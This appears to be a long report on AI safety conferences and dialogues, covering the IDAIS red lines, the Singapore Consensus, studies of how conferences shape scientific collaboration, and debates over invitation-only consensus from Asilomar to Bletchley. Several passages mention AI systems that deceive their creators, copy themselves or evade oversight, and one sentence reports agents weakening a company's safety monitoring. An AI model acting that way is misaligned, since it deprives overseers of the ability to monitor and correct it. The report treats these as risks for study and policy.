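The hosts' interests explain the summits' reduced attention to safety better than the wider guest list does. France and India were trying to attract investors, and a summit about danger is a poor setting for that. A wider guest list did not require less attention to safety, since the Bletchley declaration had already covered the digital divide and help for developing countries alongside catastrophic harm, and the UN panel's 2026 report does the same. The complaint that safety was pushed aside is mostly right about the declarations, but it mostly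 doesn't apply to the testing institutes, the scientific report and the company frameworks, which all survived.

### Scientists from rival countries

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together mainly Chinese and Western researchers, and each of the four meetings IDAIS lists ended with a consensus statement. Because scientists speak only for themselves, they can agree on more in public than governments that distrust each other, and some of them advise their governments at home. Physicists from both sides of the Cold War met on the same basis at the Pugwash conferences from 1957.

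| Meeting | Signatories included | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Bengio, Russell | Governments should register the most advanced models, and developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton | "Red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Bengio, Russell, Hinton | Countries should prepare together for AI emergencies, and developers should prove to their own governments that systems will not cross the red lines |
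| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Hinton | Developers should give assurances of safety before deployment, and countries should agree on red lines that they can verify |

*International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao, of Tsinghua University, as a signatory of each of the first three statements. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, which Bengio and Hinton have also won.

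The Beijing red lines are the most specific thing the group has produced. They rule out AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the signatories suggested in Venice that countries enforce the red lines by allowing AI products into their markets only if the developer complies with global standards, but no government has done this.

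A larger group met in Singapore on 26 April 2025, during the week of the ICLR machine learning conference there, to agree on research priorities instead of rules. The government of Singapore hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of rival companies and of several safety institutes. A planning committee wrote a draft, starting from Bengio's international report, and revised it after participants commented. The committee included Russell and Max Tegmark, who had helped draft FLI's priorities document ten years earlier, as well as Bengio and Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

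The result, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, sorts the problems into three kinds. Assessment means measuring how dangerous a system is, development means building trustworthy systems, and control means watching a system after deployment and stepping in when it misbehaves. Each layer is meant to catch some of what the others miss.

The drafters also tried to identify research that competitors could share without hurting themselves. Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but exchange safety information, because a crash hurts both of them. AI competitors might similarly share methods for testing for dangerous abilities or verifying that the other side has kept an agreement, since these methods do little to improve anyone's product. This is a more practical basis for cooperation between China and the United States than an appeal to common values. Shared research was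 also easier to agree on than the red lines, because nobody gives anything up by accepting that a problem deserves study.

### Influence or similar wording?

Two of the dangers covered by the scientists' Beijing red lines, deception and self-copying, also appear in a statement governments made ten weeks later. On 22 May 2024, ministers in Seoul recognised that severe risks could come from AI able "to evade human oversight", including through "manipulation and deception or autonomous replication and adaptation" (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024)).

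However, METR's researchers were already using the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 for tests of whether a model could copy itself to new computers and earn money to keep running, and Anthropic included such tests in its first safety framework that September. British officials worked with METR and the companies, so they could have picked the phrase up without reading anything from Beijing. The two texts also differ in substance, since the scientists wanted to prohibit these systems and the ministers promised to work with companies on safeguards. They show only that scientists and officials were worried about the same things that spring.

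A Chinese industry group published its own safety commitments in December 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found them strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments. Both include red-teaming models for severe threats, being open about what the models can do, and creating teams responsible for security. The Chinese drafters had very likely read the Seoul text, since so many items match and it had been public for seven months. But they presented their commitments as a domestic initiative, which may have made them easier to sign. Most of the companies involved had not signed in Seoul.

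Bengio's report may offer the best evidence of influence. It sorts the risks of AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Participants in a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that the same three categories now appear in Chinese AI law and shape how officials there track problems. Different groups could independently worry about deception, but they are less likely to divide up the whole subject in the same way by chance. The participants, who were anonymous under the Chatham House Rule, did not say how China came to use the categories. Several Chinese experts worked on the report, so they may have taken the categories back to China or introduced them to the report.

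## What does research on conferences show about their effect on science?

Most evidence about AI meetings consists of dates, similar wording and attendees' recollections. Researchers who study ordinary scientific conferences have better evidence because they have found cases where who met whom depended largely on chance rather than on interest in the subject.

### The meeting that a hurricane stopped

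The American Political Science Association (APSA) cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. It had already published a programme listing more than 4,000 people, which gave economists the names of a large group who had planned to attend but could not. The storm kept everyone away, whereas people who skip a conference are usually less interested or have less money than those who go.

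In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the programme to find out how often people at the same conference go on to write papers together. Co-authorship habits might have changed across the discipline between earlier years and 2012, so they added a second conference for comparison, the annual meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association. It is similar in size and format, and the storm could not have affected it because it takes place in April.

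This method is called difference-in-differences, and the EAGxAustralia researchers also used it. As an invented example, suppose that 18% of the people at APSA's earlier meetings later coauthored a paper with someone else from the same meeting, but only 15% of those on the 2012 programme did, a fall of three percentage points. If the Midwest figure fell from 15% to 14% over the same period, one of the three points probably reflects a change in the whole discipline, and the other two are the estimated effect of the cancellation.

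The method assumes that the two conferences would have changed in the same way without the storm. Campos and colleagues looked at participants' earlier publications and co-authors, and found no sign that the mix of people on either programme had changed much in 2012. More than 1,100 academics had signed a petition against meeting in Louisiana because the state did not recognise same-sex marriages, but the signatories showed no tendency to go to the Midwest meeting instead.

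The data cover both conferences from 2009 to 2012, with 17,467 academics and about 86 million possible pairs. Campos and colleagues searched for working papers and journal articles that appeared between one and about four years after each meeting. They left out pairs who were already presenting a paper together. Across all the meetings, about 15.6% of the people on a programme later coauthored a paper with someone else on it. The cancellation lowered that likelihood by 2.4 percentage points, or around 16%.

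Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017) gives different numbers for the same event. The people due to attend were expected to produce 624 joint papers but produced 548, a shortfall of 76, or 12%. The magazine counts these as papers, but the journal article describes the missing 76 as pairs of collaborators.

The 12% is a share of pairs, while the 16% is a share of people. If someone ends up with three co-authors from the conference instead of four, the number of pairs falls by one, but the number of people who collaborated doesn't change. If they end up with none instead of one, both numbers fall. The 16% also comes from a statistical model that compares each person with their own record at other meetings, while the 76 pairs come from simple averages. Simple averages for people give a fall of 1.6 points, or roughly 10%, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the method.

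The storm mainly reduced collaboration between people at different institutions, which became 17–25% less likely. Campos and colleagues found no clear effect on people at the same institution, who could meet at work. In the full sample, the storm cut the likelihood of collaborating with someone from the same broad programme theme by about half. But sharing a session made no detectable difference, which suggests that people found collaborators between sessions rather than during them.

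Pairs from the cancelled meeting who did collaborate published in journals ranked about five places lower, on a list of roughly 150, and were nine percentage points less likely to reach the top quarter. Campos and colleagues think this is because conferences help people find better partners outside their usual circle.

However, the people on the 2012 programme did not publish detectably fewer papers in total. The estimates weakly suggest that they wrote with other people instead, though the effect of missing one conference would be hard to detect in anyone's total output. The "76 lost collaborations" therefore don't mean that political science ended up with 76 fewer papers.

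The study's main weakness is that it covers one meeting in one discipline. The storm also stopped the job interviews that universities hold at APSA's meeting, although about the usual proportion of candidates found academic posts that year. The programme lists every author of each paper, including some who never planned to travel and so lost nothing when the meeting was cancelled, which probably makes the estimate too low.

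Two of the three economists, de Leon and McQuillin, used the same storm to study citations in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (2018). From a sample of 29,142 articles, they estimated that presenting an article at the conference raised its chance of being cited at least once within four years by five percentage points. They could not tell whether the talks, the dinners or the corridor conversations were responsible, because the storm cancelled all of them. Many of the papers were also unfinished, so comments from the audience might have improved them. The economists could follow the citations of only 27% of the papers presented.

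### Does hearing a talk lead people to cite it?

Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, isolated the effect of the talks. At 25 computer science conferences between 2013 and 2020, attendees could use an app called Confer to mark the papers that interested them and get a personal timetable. Sometimes two of a person's chosen talks were at the same time, so they could attend only one, but they could read both papers online.

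Teplitskiy and colleagues treated these clashes as random. They counted a person as having a full chance to hear a talk if it clashed with nothing else on that person's list, half a chance if it clashed with one other talk, a third if it clashed with two, and so on. They then checked whether the person cited the paper within two years. Their model adjusts for how often each paper is cited and how often each person cites, so they could compare people for whom a given talk clashed with people for whom it didn't.

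The sample has 2,481 users and 5,996 papers. The researchers could also study talks that people had not planned to hear, because someone who comes for one talk usually stays for the others in the session, even if only to be polite.

| | Cited within two years, with no chance to hear the talk | With a full chance | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers the person had marked | 2.4% | 3.9% | 62.5% |
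| Other papers in the same sessions | 0.4% | 0.9% | 125% |

The relative increases are large, but the absolute increases are small. A full chance to hear a talk led to one extra citation for about every 67 papers a person had marked, and one for every 200 they had not. Unmarked papers accounted for about 30% of the extra citations because there were many of them.

Nearly all of the effect came from papers close to the listener's own earlier work. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the wording of titles and abstracts, and sorted the papers into four groups by distance. In the nearest group, a full chance to attend raised citation by 2.7 percentage points for marked papers and 1.9 points for the others. In the two most distant groups, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. People may have skipped the distant talks, but they probably also find distant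 ideas harder to use, since the same pattern appeared when the researchers accounted for how close the marked papers in each session were.

The study did not record who attended each talk, so the true effect of hearing one is probably larger than the estimate. Attendees may also have removed clashes with the talks they cared about most, which would exaggerate the effect. To check this, the researchers dropped every case without a clash, and the estimate for marked papers rose from 1.5 to 4.3 points. They take this as support for their method. It does suggest that removed clashes did not create the effect, but an estimate that nearly triples when half the data is dropped is imprecise. Most of the data also come from two conferences on how people use computers, and a citation can be a courtesy rather than a sign of influence.

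Head and colleagues found a similar pattern among mathematicians, according to *Comments are welcome* (Minondo, 2020). Those who had been at the same meeting were more likely to cite each other, especially if one had presented the cited paper in a session the other took part in. But people in the same session tend to work on the same problems, so they would cite each other more anyway.

Minondo's own results are less favourable to conferences. He followed papers by new economics PhDs from leading American departments and counted the comments, seminars and conferences acknowledged in each. Papers with more comments from individuals and more seminars appeared in better journals. Conference presentations made no difference once he controlled for those two. Most of the papers had not been presented at any conference, so the estimate is imprecise, but it fits the finding from the cancelled APSA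 meeting that conferences help mainly by introducing people rather than by improving their papers.

### Putting people in small groups

At most conferences, people choose whom to talk to, so it is unsurprising that those who talk a lot also end up working together. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), an American funder, runs meetings called Scialogs where the organisers make much of that choice. About 50 early-career scientists and ten senior ones spend three days together. A computer program assigns them to discussions of around ten people and to smaller groups of three or four. At the end, participants form teams of two to four and compete for seed grants.

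Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021), in *Catalyzing collaborations*, studied four of these meetings, with 254 participants and 4,897 possible pairs. They measured a pair's interaction as the time the two spent in the same group divided by the size of the group, because people in larger groups hear less from each other member. Pairs who applied for a grant together had interacted 63% more than other pairs. The difference is modest, equivalent to an extra 15 minutes in a group of four or 45 minutes in a group of twelve.

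The scheduling program might still have put likely partners together by chance. To test this, Zajdela and colleagues compared one meeting's real timetable with 2,500 others that the organisers could have picked, all of which the program had rated about as highly. If contact made no difference, the pairs who teamed up should have had about as much time together in the alternatives as in the real timetable. They had more time together in the real timetable than in over 99% of the alternatives.

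The effect was most striking among pairs at that meeting who had not known each other at all. About one in seven of the pairs who shared a small group applied for a grant together, compared with fewer than one in fifty of those who could have shared a group under another timetable but did not. Sharing a group multiplied the odds of applying together by 8.7.

Zajdela and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which a pair's probability of collaborating rises while they talk and falls when they stop. In the simplest version, it always returns to its starting level, as if the two had forgotten each other. In the full version, the probability can settle at two levels, a low one for strangers and a higher one for people who remember each other, with a barrier between them. Conversation lowers the barrier as a catalyst would, an idea borrowed from chemistry. If a pair talks intensely enough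 for long enough, their probability of collaborating crosses the barrier and stays at the higher level after the conversation ends. If they talk too little, it falls back to the lower level.

The model implies that the same total time does more good when a few pairs get a lot of it than when everyone gets a little. It fitted the data better than seven alternatives at all four meetings. Its advantage was smallest at an astrophysics meeting where many participants already knew each other, and where a formula based only on how well people knew each other beforehand did almost as well.

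These results cover only grant applications, which people wrote within hours of meeting and with money on offer. Many of these teams may never have published anything. Pairs who had interacted more were no more likely to win a grant.

A randomised experiment supports this. According to Campos and colleagues, Boudreau and colleagues (2017) tested how much the effort of finding a partner holds back collaboration, even within one institution. They held an information event about a grant at Harvard Medical School and randomly assigned attendees to small brainstorming rooms. Attendees were 75% more likely to apply for the grant with someone from their own room than with someone from another. The eightfold effect at the Scialog was much larger, but those scientists were all strangers and spent three days at a meeting designed to create teams. Random assignment makes the Harvard result more trustworthy,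 though the study also followed collaborations only as far as the grant application.

### Decades of meetings, and years without them

*Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (Buehler, Daley and Demes, 2024) is a study of a programme that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research ran for almost 40 years. It brought cosmologists, particle physicists and gravity specialists together at regular meetings, and funded travel and small collaborative grants rather than their main research. The researchers matched each of the programme's 93 members with a co-author of similar age, output and number of collaborators.

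Both groups wrote more joint papers over time, but the members formed a much denser network, and other researchers cited their work more. Some of this is almost true by definition, because the members belonged to one programme, while the 93 people in the comparison group had never been a team. The institute also picked its members for their promise, and matching on output does not fully correct for that. Membership may also have raised members' output and number of co-authors, in which case matching on those measures hides part of the effect. The study shows that people who meet for decades write together, but it provides little evidence of how good their work would have been without the programme.

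During the First World War and for some years after it, the organisers of international conferences shut out scientists from Germany and its allies. Iaria and colleagues (2018), whose work Minondo summarises, found that scientists on the two sides cited each other less. The war also disrupted the post and left much bitterness, so the ban was only one of several possible causes. Still, of these studies, this one comes closest to the situation of AI researchers in China and the West, and it gives some reason to think that keeping them apart would slow the exchange of ideas.

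### Online or in person?

The pandemic forced RCSA to hold its Scialogs by video from autumn 2020. In *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), Zajdela, Abrams and colleagues compared five of the online meetings with four held in person, which had 573 participants between them. They added data on more than 250,000 pairs of physicists at three large conferences.

Daniel Abrams, who leads the research, once wondered "if there is actually any value in conferences beyond tourism", according to Northwestern University's *Study reveals why in person conferences still matter in a virtual world* (2025). Online and in-person meetings of similar size were about equally good at producing teams, but assigned groups mattered more online and informal contact mattered more in person. Richard Wiener, who started the Scialogs, suggests in RCSA's *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences?* (2025) that online participants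 had fewer chances to meet informally, such as at meals. The organisers tried an online happy hour, but few people wanted another video call after a day of them.

Online meetings were about half as effective as in-person ones at building a group in which many people know each other. Similarly, attendees at EAGxVirtual 2022, an online effective altruism conference, reported about half as many new connections as attendees at in-person effective altruism conferences.

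The online and in-person Scialogs differed in more than format. The online meetings lasted two days instead of three, gave participants an extra week to write proposals, and took place during a pandemic. RCSA runs the meetings, and several of its staff helped write the paper. Its decision to return to meeting in person is consistent with the findings but isn't additional evidence for them.

Combining in-person and remote attendance has its own problems. At a 2024 conference on microbial ecology, some people gathered at local hubs and others joined from home. *MEEhubs2024* reports from a survey that those at home had fewer scientific discussions and got less recognition, and that some felt like second-class participants. People chose how to attend, so part of the difference may come from who stayed at home.

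### What carries over to AI safety

All of these studies concern established fields, and nearly all count joint papers, joint applications or citations. Some of the findings still apply to AI meetings, although their organisers have usually had other aims, such as starting a new field, getting people to change careers or establishing a norm.

The evidence is strongest for small workshops. About ten people worked on the same problems for a week at one MIRI workshop. If they spent eight hours a day together for six days, each pair had nearly ten hours of contact by Zajdela and colleagues' measure, compared with a quarter of an hour for each pair in a half-hour Scialog group of four. MIRI's workshops very likely led to collaborations, and the joint reports of December 2013 show that at least one did. But the Scialog data also suggest that more contact does not make a project better, and Open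 Philanthropy's reviewers were unimpressed by much of the work MIRI sent them in 2016.

If a conference changes who writes with whom but not how much they write, it does less for political science as a whole than the 76 pairs lost to the cancelled APSA meeting suggest. But a new field can gain from such a change. If a mathematician writes a paper on AI safety after a workshop instead of one on something else, AI safety has gained a paper. Organisers who want to build a field are trying to cause this kind of displacement.

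A large conference has a small effect on any one person. Because of the storm, APSA lost about one pair of collaborators for every 55 people on the programme. RCSA reports that its small Scialog meetings, both online and in person, were much better at creating collaborations than large physics conferences, although physicists at a meeting of 10,000 don't compete in teams for a grant as Scialog participants do. EA Global is a large conference, but its attendees spend much of their time in booked one-on-one conversations, so the Scialog results are more relevant to it than the APSA results. The Scialog results don't show whether such conversations lead anyone to change careers.

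Seniority also affects who talks to whom. In *Building connections*, Génois, Zens and colleagues (2019) gave participants at two conferences in Cologne badges that recorded when they stood face to face. Professors met fewer people than other participants and spent less time with each, although they stayed just as long. Génois and colleagues suspect that younger researchers need the contacts more. A student who goes to a large conference hoping to win over a famous scientist may therefore talk mostly to other students. This could be good for a young field, since those students will be each other's colleagues for decades.

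The finding that talks mainly spread ideas close to listeners' own work matters most for the safety workshops at machine learning conferences. It suggests that even a good talk on superintelligence would have had little effect on a computer vision specialist's later work, and that a talk on how image classifiers fail with unfamiliar data had a better chance. This evidence supports the decision by Jacob Steinhardt and other organisers to restate safety problems in machine learning terms. It also counts against the Singularity Summits, where a talk on AI risk might follow one on genomics. However, an average over thousands of papers can obscure the rare listener who takes up a distant idea and changes direction, and a new field may need only a few such people.

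There is almost no research on the effects of consensus meetings such as the one at Asilomar in 2017. The nearest study is about people who help write international policy guidelines. *Do Researchers Benefit Career-wise from Involvement in International Policy Guideline Development?* (2025) compares their publications from 2016 to 2021 with those of similar researchers. Other scientists cited the guideline writers' collaborative papers somewhat more often, but there was no difference for their other papers. If one picked a collaborative paper at random from each group, the guideline writer's would have more citations only slightly more often than the other way round. The study is evidence about the guideline writers' careers and doesn't show whether anyone followed the guidelines.

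Sociologists and management scholars have studied how conferences help new fields take shape and gain legitimacy. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite two such studies, one on philosophy and one on cochlear implants. Case studies like these can describe how a meeting changed what people in a field took for granted, but they can't show what would have happened without the meeting.

The methods used to measure a conference's effect on co-authorship would be hard to apply to its effect on norms. If a storm had cancelled the 2017 Asilomar conference, economists could have compared the later papers of the people who had planned to attend with those of similar researchers. Measuring the effect of the Asilomar principles would have required a comparable AI industry that had not been exposed to them.

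## Is consensus from invitation-only meetings trustworthy and fair?

Outsiders can doubt a shared view published by the guests at a private meeting for two separate reasons. The view may be poor evidence of what experts in the field think, and the guests may have had no right to decide which problems deserve attention. A random sample of AI researchers would be excellent evidence of what AI researchers think, but would leave out the billions of other people whom AI affects. Elected ministers have some right to set rules, but the conclusions they reach at a meeting are weak evidence about the science.

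### How 60% becomes 90%

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 600 think advanced AI needs some new safeguard and 400 do not. Conference organisers mostly invite people whose work they know, and people who care about the subject are more likely to accept. If 30% of the supporters attend but only 5% of the others, the conference has 180 supporters and 20 opponents, so 90% of the guests hold a view that 60% of the field holds. Even though nobody rigged the result, the view would just meet the 90% threshold that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used at Asilomar in 2017.

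In general, the ratio of supporters to opponents in the room equals their ratio in the field multiplied by how much more likely supporters are to attend. Here supporters outnumber opponents by 1.5 to 1 in the field and are six times as likely to attend, so they outnumber opponents by 9 to 1 in the room. With the same factor of six, a view that only 20% of the field holds would have a 60% majority at the conference. Inviting more people in the same way would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

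A reader who knows only the result has to work backwards:

| How much likelier supporters were to attend | Support in the field, if 90% of the room agrees |
|---|---|
| No likelier | 90% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 6 times | 60% |
| 9 times | 50% |
| 20 times | 31% |

A 90% vote is decent evidence of majority support in the field unless supporters were more than nine times as likely as opponents to attend. A difference that large is possible. At least 18 of the 79 people in FLI's Puerto Rico photograph already had ties to organisations concerned with AI risk, though such people were a tiny fraction of all AI researchers. But the organisers had also recruited many guests without such ties, so the difference in attendance between people who agreed with the open letter and people who didn't was probably much smaller.

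Organisers could, with little effort, reduce the uncertainty about whether a consensus is trustworthy by publishing whom they invited, who declined and how people voted. FLI published a list of participants in 2017, but a list of invitations would be more useful because it would show whether absent critics had been invited. For the 2017 principles, FLI published only the threshold for adoption, not the vote counts.

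A survey of the whole field would be better still, but it has a selection problem too, as the 15% response rate to the 2023 survey of AI authors suggests. If supporters of a view were twice as likely to reply as opponents, 60% support in the field would show up as 75% in the survey.

Agreement is also more informative when the guests had reasons to disagree. The biologists who met in 1975 gave something up when they accepted limits on their own experiments. The Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety are too few to represent researchers in either place, but their joint statements show that people working under rival governments can accept the same red lines.

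### Who decided what counted as a risk?

Even an accurate record of expert opinion would not answer the complaint about fairness. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha made that complaint in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2015 as American scientists prepared for a summit on editing human genes. They argue that the 1975 biologists narrowed the question to the risks they understood best, so everyone else had to accept their account of what was at stake. They don't accuse the biologists of lying about those risks, but they say the narrowing let scientists later dismiss as misinformed any members of the public who raised other issues.

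The 1975 participants mostly discussed how to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory. Nobody from the developing world took part. The agenda excluded biosecurity and ethics, as well as the deliberate release of altered organisms, because the participants felt unable to assess the risks of release reliably. Genetically modified crops later caused the most bitter dispute in the field. Activists destroyed test plots, consumers organised boycotts, and governments fought a case at the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha see this as the public reopening all the questions the scientists had excluded. They also quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

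The history of genetically modified crops fits this argument but doesn't prove it. The crops reached shops about two decades after the conference, and people who disliked corporate control of seeds would probably have objected even if the biologists had spent a session on farming. The point about motives is harder to answer. *Trust in Science*, an article about the proposed ban on heritable gene editing, quotes Paul Berg, an organiser of the 1975 conference, recalling that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". People who call a meeting partly to avoid a public debate can't easily claim to have acted on the public's behalf.

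Berg believed that the conference had won the public's trust. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this kind of self-regulation may secure acquiescence for a while but has ended in "reactive distrust". Congress never passed a law on the research, which fits Berg's view, but some cities soon made their own rules, which is more consistent with Hurlbut's.

### The organisers' doubts in 2000

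In February 2000 the lawyer Alexander Capron, who had warned the 1975 participants about society's likely reaction to an accident, brought many of the original leaders back to Asilomar. He added historians, ethicists, social scientists and government officials, and asked whether the earlier outcome would still be possible or desirable. In an article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), Capron recalls a consensus that the first conference succeeded only because its organisers deliberately restricted it to safety. Critics and organisers thus agree that the conference kept to a narrow question, which made agreement possible but left out much of what people later fought over.

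Commercial interests were the other reason for doubt. Krieger (2000), in *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits*, reported that the 50 participants worried about companies hiding their failures. Five months earlier, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger had died in a gene therapy experiment at an institute whose director had founded a company that partly financed it. A congressman's review then found that researchers had filed 652 of 691 reports of serious adverse effects late. Maxine Singer, who had helped lead the 1975 effort, said she and her colleagues had not foreseen venture capital, or scientists who invest in their own research and hide bad results. According to Blue and Hogan, participants concluded that such conflicts of interest undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves, and that future meetings needed a wider range of people.

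This meeting was also invitation-only and issued no formal statement, so its "consensus" has to be inferred from what people wrote afterwards. But many of the guests had made the 1975 model famous and had an interest in its reputation, so their doubts about it are more persuasive than an outsider's would be.

### Three charges against the 2017 principles

Blue and Hogan extend the criticism to FLI's Asilomar principles. They accuse FLI of using the conference to set the agenda, shutting out the public and strengthening the industry's control over AI policy.

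Blue and Hogan argue that the agenda was longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a major priority now. They say that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as surveillance and discrimination. FLI did want researchers to take long-term risks more seriously, but most of the 23 principles are about other things, such as privacy. Blue and Hogan also don't show that attention to future harm reduced attention to present harm.

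Blue and Hogan's account of the beliefs involved is also unreliable. They credit Nick Bostrom with the concept of effective altruism and define it as a belief in creating wealth, though other people founded the movement and it is mainly about how to give money and choose careers. People also don't have to be longtermists to worry about a catastrophe that could kill people now alive. In 2024, Blue and Hogan called the dangers abstract and largely unknown, but that description has become less accurate. By October 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its own agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

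The charge about public input is the best supported, since the wider public had no part in choosing the topics or drafting the text. Blue and Hogan weaken the point by assuming that people who were absent had been excluded. They name six scholars critical of the industry, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who neither attended nor signed, but they have no record of whom FLI invited. They also list the Distributed AI Research Institute as absent, though Gebru founded it in 2021, four years after the conference. Their claim that nobody represented the perspectives of disadvantaged groups is hard to reconcile with the fact that the head of the American Civil Liberties Union attended.

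Berg warned in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should agree on rules with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate the research, "it will simply be too late". Companies already employed many of the leading AI researchers by 2017, so by Berg's standard the Asilomar model was a poor choice for AI from the start.

The evidence that FLI served those companies is much weaker. Blue and Hogan write that much of the programme dealt with permitting innovation and getting around regulation, but the session description on law that they quote is about how to update legal systems and treaties to make them fairer and keep pace with AI. FLI later demanded a pause and then a ban on superintelligence, which would have badly hurt the companies. It would be fairer to criticise the credit the companies did get, to some extent, for endorsing principles that obliged them to do nothing.

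### The case for closed doors

Organisers have good reasons for choosing their guests. Some things are hard to say openly, as with the postdoc and the professor who hid the same interest in AI safety from each other. People from rival companies or countries need some confidence that a tentative remark won't appear in a headline. A specialist can have perhaps twenty useful conversations in a weekend, so the proportion of guests with relevant expertise matters more than their total number.

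Organisers can also argue that broader meetings fail to agree. Berg doubted that anyone could repeat the 1975 Asilomar conference on a more divisive subject. In a 2008 essay quoted in InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, he wrote that a conference seeking consensus among such contentious views would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation".

The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 partly supports his view. According to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), the 300 participants came from 25 countries and included artists, journalists, social scientists and members of Indigenous organisations. They split into five groups on subjects from bioweapons to AI, and produced 27 separate "entreaties" instead of one statement. Each entreaty needed the support of only 10% of participants. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific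 Reckoning Returns* gives the minimum as 30 named authors or endorsers. Up to 90% of participants could therefore have disagreed with any one entreaty.

Making Science Public distinguishes the promise made in 1975 from the 27 entreaties. The biologists in 1975 promised to restrain themselves, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could turn their promise into a rule. An entreaty asks somebody else to act, so its signatories have promised nothing a regulator could adopt. The 27 entreaties are probably a more honest record of what the participants thought, but they are much less useful as policy.

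The broader guest list did not settle the argument about legitimacy either. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that civil society groups issued a statement during the meeting challenging its right to propose policy. One of the fifty younger people invited as "Next Generation Leaders" wrote, in an article that GMWatch excerpts, that most participants effectively worked in biotechnology. Participants were still selected, so the meeting shows what happens when organisers relax the demand for agreement, but not what would happen at a fully open meeting.

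Candour doesn't require as much secrecy as FLI imposed in Puerto Rico. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference admitted journalists and taped the sessions. The arguments for privacy justify closing a discussion for a few days, but not concealing how the organisers chose the guests or how many people voted against the text.

### Should EA Global admit everyone?

EA Global publishes no consensus, so the dispute about its admissions is mostly about access to people, jobs and money. In 2022 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, proposed letting anyone attend. The latest EA Global had drawn about 1,500 people, while NeurIPS drew some 13,000, so the organizers were choosing to keep EA Global small.

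Alexander doubted that anyone could reliably identify promising people, citing himself and the journalist Kelsey Piper, neither of whom had looked impressive in their early twenties. Organisers who select for promise will tend to choose people who fit their current idea of it, which is a serious problem for a movement that wants new ideas. Some conscientious people never apply, for fear of taking a better candidate's place. When Alexander mentioned in a group of five that he had done this, two of the others said they had stopped applying for similar reasons. As a compromise, he suggested letting anyone attend but limiting the networking app to selected people.

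The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) employee who ran the conference replied that a more open event in 2016 had had drawbacks, and that a larger crowd could leave attendees less time for their most valuable conversations. He thought a two-tier app might cause more resentment than it prevented. He also said that places were not limited, so nobody who got in was displacing anyone. CEA's website and acceptance emails had both implied otherwise, and he had the wording changed.

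CEA asked attendees in San Francisco about the size of the event. About 53% wanted to keep it the same, 34% wanted it bigger and 14% wanted it smaller. As the organiser acknowledged, the respondents were all people who had been admitted. The results did not include the views of people CEA had rejected or who had never applied.

Other people described both benefits and harms of selective admission. One regular attendee was more willing to meet strangers because CEA had already vetted them. CEA turned down a software developer twice but admitted the developer's partner, who was new to the movement and wanted to go for fun. The developer felt rejected by effective altruism as a whole and changed plans partly as a result. Someone else said they had made two career choices partly to gain credibility in the movement, including so that they could keep getting into events like this. Using invented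 figures, Alexander estimated that if CEA rejected 1,000 people a year, and 5% left in anger while another 5% who would otherwise have stayed drifted away, the movement would lose 100 people. CEA thought the discouragement was real but relatively small.

Piper's case turned out to be a weak example, because people who had known her as a student said she was obviously promising even then. Alexander's point about fit is stronger, and it matters for AI safety. A conference that selects people for their grasp of the movement's ideas is a poor place to find out whether those ideas are wrong. CEA kept its admissions bar and continued to direct newer people to the regional EAGx events, where the bar is lower. That policy is reasonable for a networking event, but harder to defend while many people treat an invitation as proof of belonging. CEA doesn't intend this and can't easily prevent it.

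### The protest over Bletchley

A government has to meet a higher standard than a charity, because it acts for people who never chose to join. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners objected to it in a letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called it a "closed door event" that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They also thought it focused too much on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The signatories wanted governments to discuss people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm, or who are unfairly profiled by a lender because of their postcode.

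Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had already attributed the limit of about 100 guests to the venue's small size. This is a weak reason, since the government had picked the venue. Sunak had a better argument for the choice of subject. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reports that, in a speech four days before the letter, he said people need not lose sleep over existential risks yet, but that the consequences would be so serious that governments should agree on what the risks were.

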